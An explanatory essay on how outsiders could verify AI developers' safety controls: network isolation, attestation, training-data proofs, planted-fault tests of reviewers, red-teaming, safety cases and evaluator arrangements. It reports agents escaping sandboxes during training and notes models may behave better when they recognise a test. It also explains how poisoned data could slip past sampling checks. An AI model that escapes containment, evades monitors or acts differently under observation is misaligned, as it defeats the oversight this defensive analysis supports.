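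Checking isolation is easier, since the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips are computing. But a cap on outgoing data that suits ordinary service is too high to protect the model's weights. At 100 kilobytes a second per rack, a thief would need 116 days to copy a one-terabyte model through one rack's link, but only a little over a day through 100 racks at once, so the cap has to apply to the total that leaves the site.

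A verifier could also re-run a sample of the recorded requests on the declared model and check that the answers match. Existing prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained, partly because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. If a thief could hide data only in that 1%, copying it through 100 racks would take about four months instead of a day. During training the model changes every few minutes, so the verifier would also need the saved version that produced each answer.

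### Checking what software ran

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about the software it is running. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts in each chip. When a machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that fingerprint with the key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved list.

A match doesn't mean the software is behaving as intended. OpenAI's package service could have passed this check in July while agents were using flaws in it to reach the internet, because the program was genuine.

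A signed build shows that a program came from the company's build server. An outsider who doesn't trust the server can ask for a reproducible build, in which a second party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file. That party has to see the code, which developers guard closely.

In an append-only log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry alters every fingerprint that follows. An outsider can keep just the latest fingerprint, a few dozen characters long, and use it months later to detect changes to earlier entries. Several outsiders should compare fingerprints, in case the company shows each of them a different log.

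| Record | What it can establish | What the outsider takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded | The chip's maker, the secrecy of its key, and that nobody tampered with the hardware |
| Signed, reproducible build | Which source code a program came from | The tools that built it, and somebody's judgement that the code is safe |
| Append-only log | That nobody changed past entries | That the entries were true and complete to begin with |

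These records cover only the machines that produce them, so an inspector could count the accelerators in the hall and ask about any that had not attested. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests tamper-detecting power meters, which could show that a supposedly idle row of machines was busy.

### Proving what data a model learned from

A log can show that a developer approved a dataset, but not that the model was trained only on that dataset. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites a method for checking this from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that the training run will use, keeps the training data in the order it was used, and saves the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training between one saved version and the next, and checks that the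 resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. Models also temporarily memorise text they have just been trained on, so the verifier can test whether a saved version has memorised the data reportedly used just before it was saved.

Repeating the whole run would double the computation required, so the verifier has to sample. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten, chosen at random. A developer that used undeclared data in 300 intervals would have about a 97% chance of being caught. If all the undeclared data were in one interval, the chance would fall to 1%. An attacker with 250 poisoned documents could put them all in one interval, or spread them so thinly that the verifier could not distinguish their effect on the weights from rounding errors.

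This check is therefore better at exposing a large undeclared dataset than a small act of sabotage. It also does not show whether the declared data is harmless. If the poisoned documents came in with an approved web crawl, an accurate proof would include them.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the provenance of training data among the things that verifiers could check now or fairly soon. That is plausible for signed records but optimistic for proof of what data a frontier model was trained on. The published experiments used much smaller models, and no frontier developer appears to have offered such a proof by late 2026. Purely cryptographic proofs would let verifiers check a training run without seeing the data, but they still require far too much computing power for frontier models.

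Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model generates much of its own training material during the run. The verifier would need a record of every attempt and score, and the same task environments. Offline training helps because saved web pages will be unchanged when the verifier repeats the run.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The most direct test of human judgement is to slip harmful changes into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags.

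If reviewers miss a share *p* of harmful changes, the chance that they catch all of *n* planted ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 5%, reviewers would catch all 60 planted faults only 4.6% of the time. So if they do catch all 60, an outsider can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. The table gives the same upper limit for other results:

| Faults planted | Upper limit if reviewers catch all | Upper limit if they miss one |
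|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

In the earlier example, the trusted code that guards the boundary gets about 50 changes a day. Testers could plant one fault each working day and finish 60 in 12 weeks. Establishing a limit of 1% at that rate would take more than a year, and the staff and their tools would have changed by then.

The calculation assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones, so catching 60 obvious faults is little evidence that a team would catch a subtle one. The limit is also an average across fault types. A team that caught 20 bad network rules, 20 missing monitors and 20 altered graders has shown only that it misses fewer than about 14% of each type. An outsider should write the faults, because a company that sets its own test can make it easy. The faults should draw on real incidents and on attacks that AI agents devise. Reviewers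 mustn't know which changes are tests, and the gate has to block every planted fault even after somebody approves it.

AI reviewers need the same test, though a capable model may recognise a planted fault as a test and behave better than usual.

OpenAI has done something close to this with its monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the July attack, and the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one test of an attack OpenAI already knew about. By the formula above, catching one fault out of one is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95%.

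### Review times and refusal rates

Collecting ordinary records of the approval process takes less effort than planting faults, but the records are easier to manipulate. An approval ten seconds after a 400-line change arrives is good evidence that nobody read it, but a 20-minute delay is only weak evidence that somebody did, because the reviewer may have left the page open without reading the change.

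Refusal rates have a similar weakness. A team that never refuses a change may have excellent engineers or inattentive reviewers, and outsiders can't tell which from the rate alone. If managers set a target, reviewers can meet it by refusing changes over trivial points of style.

A second review of changes that the first reviewer has already approved is harder to fake. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI does this in some of its automated monitoring, giving a further check to a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screen. Frontier RL runs skip that screen and go straight to the more thorough check, so the sample doesn't measure what the monitoring misses in those runs. If an outside auditor rechecked a random 5% of approved changes and found two dangerous ones, there would probably be about 40 among all the approved changes, though with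 so few cases the true number could be much lower or higher. The recheck finds only faults that the second reviewer can recognise.

Help Net Security describes an analysis in which researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn that reviewers tend to accept the coding agent's own account of its change. An auditor could test this by withholding that account from a random half of reviewers and checking whether they refuse more changes. The researchers also warn that permission exceptions pile up and that staff trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything. An auditor can count the exceptions and the trimmed rules from an accurate log. A rising number of exceptions would be a warning even if every approval looked careful.

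### What red-teaming can prove

A red team that gets through a boundary proves that the boundary can fail, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the boundary is sound, because the team may have lacked the skill, the time or the right starting point. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) includes the limits of red-teaming among the problems that weaken developers' safety assessments.

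An outsider judging a red-team exercise would want a list of what the team attacked and of every change since. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI hardened and red-teamed its research environments during the August pause. About a month later, a model in training got out through a wrong setting. OpenAI hasn't said whether the August work covered that part of the network, so the red team may have missed the flaw, never looked there, or finished before somebody introduced it.

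Two teams working separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If one finds 20, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated five or so undiscovered. This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams don't think alike. Two teams of agents running on the same model would probably find and miss many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Using different developers' models would be more informative, as would planting some flaws in the test copy and seeing what share the team finds.

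### Safety cases for training

A safety case is meant to combine evidence like this into an argument that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI applies the idea before deployment, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

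An outsider could test several commitments in the guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviews of training data by agents and people, agent transcripts in write-once storage, and red-teaming with saved versions of the model in training. The red team should attack every service the model could access, including the cache of saved web pages. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, adds that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

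OpenAI has since announced a "Control Room" that it says can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command. This is even easier to test, because an inspector could pick a run at random, give the command and time the result. The automatic stop that failed in September would have failed this test too.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list much better than current practice but not enough to make a sufficiently advanced model safe. He would count an attempt to break out as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would let outsiders see how often such attempts occur before one succeeds. He also distrusts arguments that list known risks one by one, because they can omit a risk nobody thought of.

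The larger weakness is that everyone who approves the case works for OpenAI. A veto is more meaningful if managers sometimes use it, so an outsider would want to know how many runs they had stopped or changed. The guidelines also cover only RL, not pretraining or everyday use of models by staff.

### Who would do the checking

A company's staff know the systems best and can see everything, but they depend on the company for their jobs. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could discourage others from talking to outsiders. The UN Scientific Advisory Board treats whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits, software records and hardware.

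Embedded evaluators work inside the company but for another employer. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, though Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its inspectors.

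OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms are narrower:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; needs confirmation before it can publish what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run at first; the terms of a second study, of monitoring, are not final |
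| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi points out that none of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Nor does any of them appear to have the job of inspecting the cluster's network or testing its approvers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and decides which staff they may speak to. The agreements are still useful, since Transluce will see safety case documents and METR will be able to sample the records of a real training run. But they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised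 in September.

Routine work such as counting links, timing a shutdown and planting faults needs more people than METR has. Paid auditors could do it, but they have a reason to please the company that pays them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it. An auditor paid directly by the company would fail the second condition, so the money would have to come through a regulator or an industry fund. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027 that could run such a fund, although the companies under audit would be its founders.

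Governments can require AI companies to give outsiders access. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy proposal from 2026, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as in big banks and nuclear plants. It would also have federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. Examiners would otherwise have no agreed standard to check against. Lawsuits can also force access, but more slowly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over 80 alleged cases of lost control. A court could order the company to hand over records.

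Verification is hardest between rival states, because each has to assume that the other is hiding something and that the other's inspectors are spies. Inspecting declared sites would not reveal a secret one, and past intelligence estimates of other countries' hidden weapons were typically off by about 15%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no agreement on whether chips could be used for verification. Experts' estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the American government to speed up this research now, so that an agreement is possible if one becomes necessary.

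### What laws and accords require

Existing rules mostly deal with models that a company releases, while the escapes of 2026 happened during training and testing.

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closest to requiring an outside check. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. According to ITPro, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessment of its safety controls. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as supporting that commitment, which suggests that the wording can be interpreted broadly.

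California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to send the state summaries, normally every quarter. The analysis that Help Net Security describes found no one at the companies publicly named as responsible for either task. The law relies on the company's own account and does not require inspectors to visit the cluster.

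The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on, which could include a training cluster. The European Commission can demand documents from developers, but "adequate" leaves open whether a cluster needs an air gap or just a good firewall. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, applies its risk process to models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models evading oversight. It might not cover a model that escapes during training, before any deployment.

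The American government also asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Training is over by then, so the check comes too late to contain it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the government doesn't plan to publish the framework it uses. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognises that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to help write best practice that could later become formal standards, but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

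None of these instruments appears to require an air gap or human approval of each change. OpenAI wants stronger rules. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A company that has already paid for isolation has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too, but that doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

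### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector with full access could leak anything they see. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. But the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, reviewers may be unable to explain that a task environment rewards cheating without describing how the company trains its models.

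Inspection can weaken security too. A map of a cluster's links is very useful to an attacker, and a network tap is an extra device that somebody could compromise. RAND's rules for its highest security level would keep an inspector's own equipment out of the isolated network. The inspector could instead choose equipment at random from the site's stock, test one piece elsewhere and use another on site.

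How much an inspection reveals about the developer's private material depends on the claim being checked. Checking network links reveals little, because the inspector needs to see only cables, destinations and amounts of traffic. To check software and data, the inspector must either see the material or use a technique that hides it, such as confidential computing, a feature of recent chips. The developer supplies its private files, both sides agree on the program that will examine them, and the inspector learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this protection probably wouldn't hold against every state. For rival governments, it suggests neutral data centres that both sides build and guard, which would be slow and expensive.

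Tests of human judgement pose a different problem, because an outsider who understands the code well enough to plant a convincing fault also knows how to attack the cluster. A developer would reasonably want to vet that person, but the more say it has over who is chosen, the less independent the test becomes. Anthropic's arrangement with METR doesn't solve this problem, but it is a workable compromise on publication, because readers learn that something is missing and whether METR thinks it should be.
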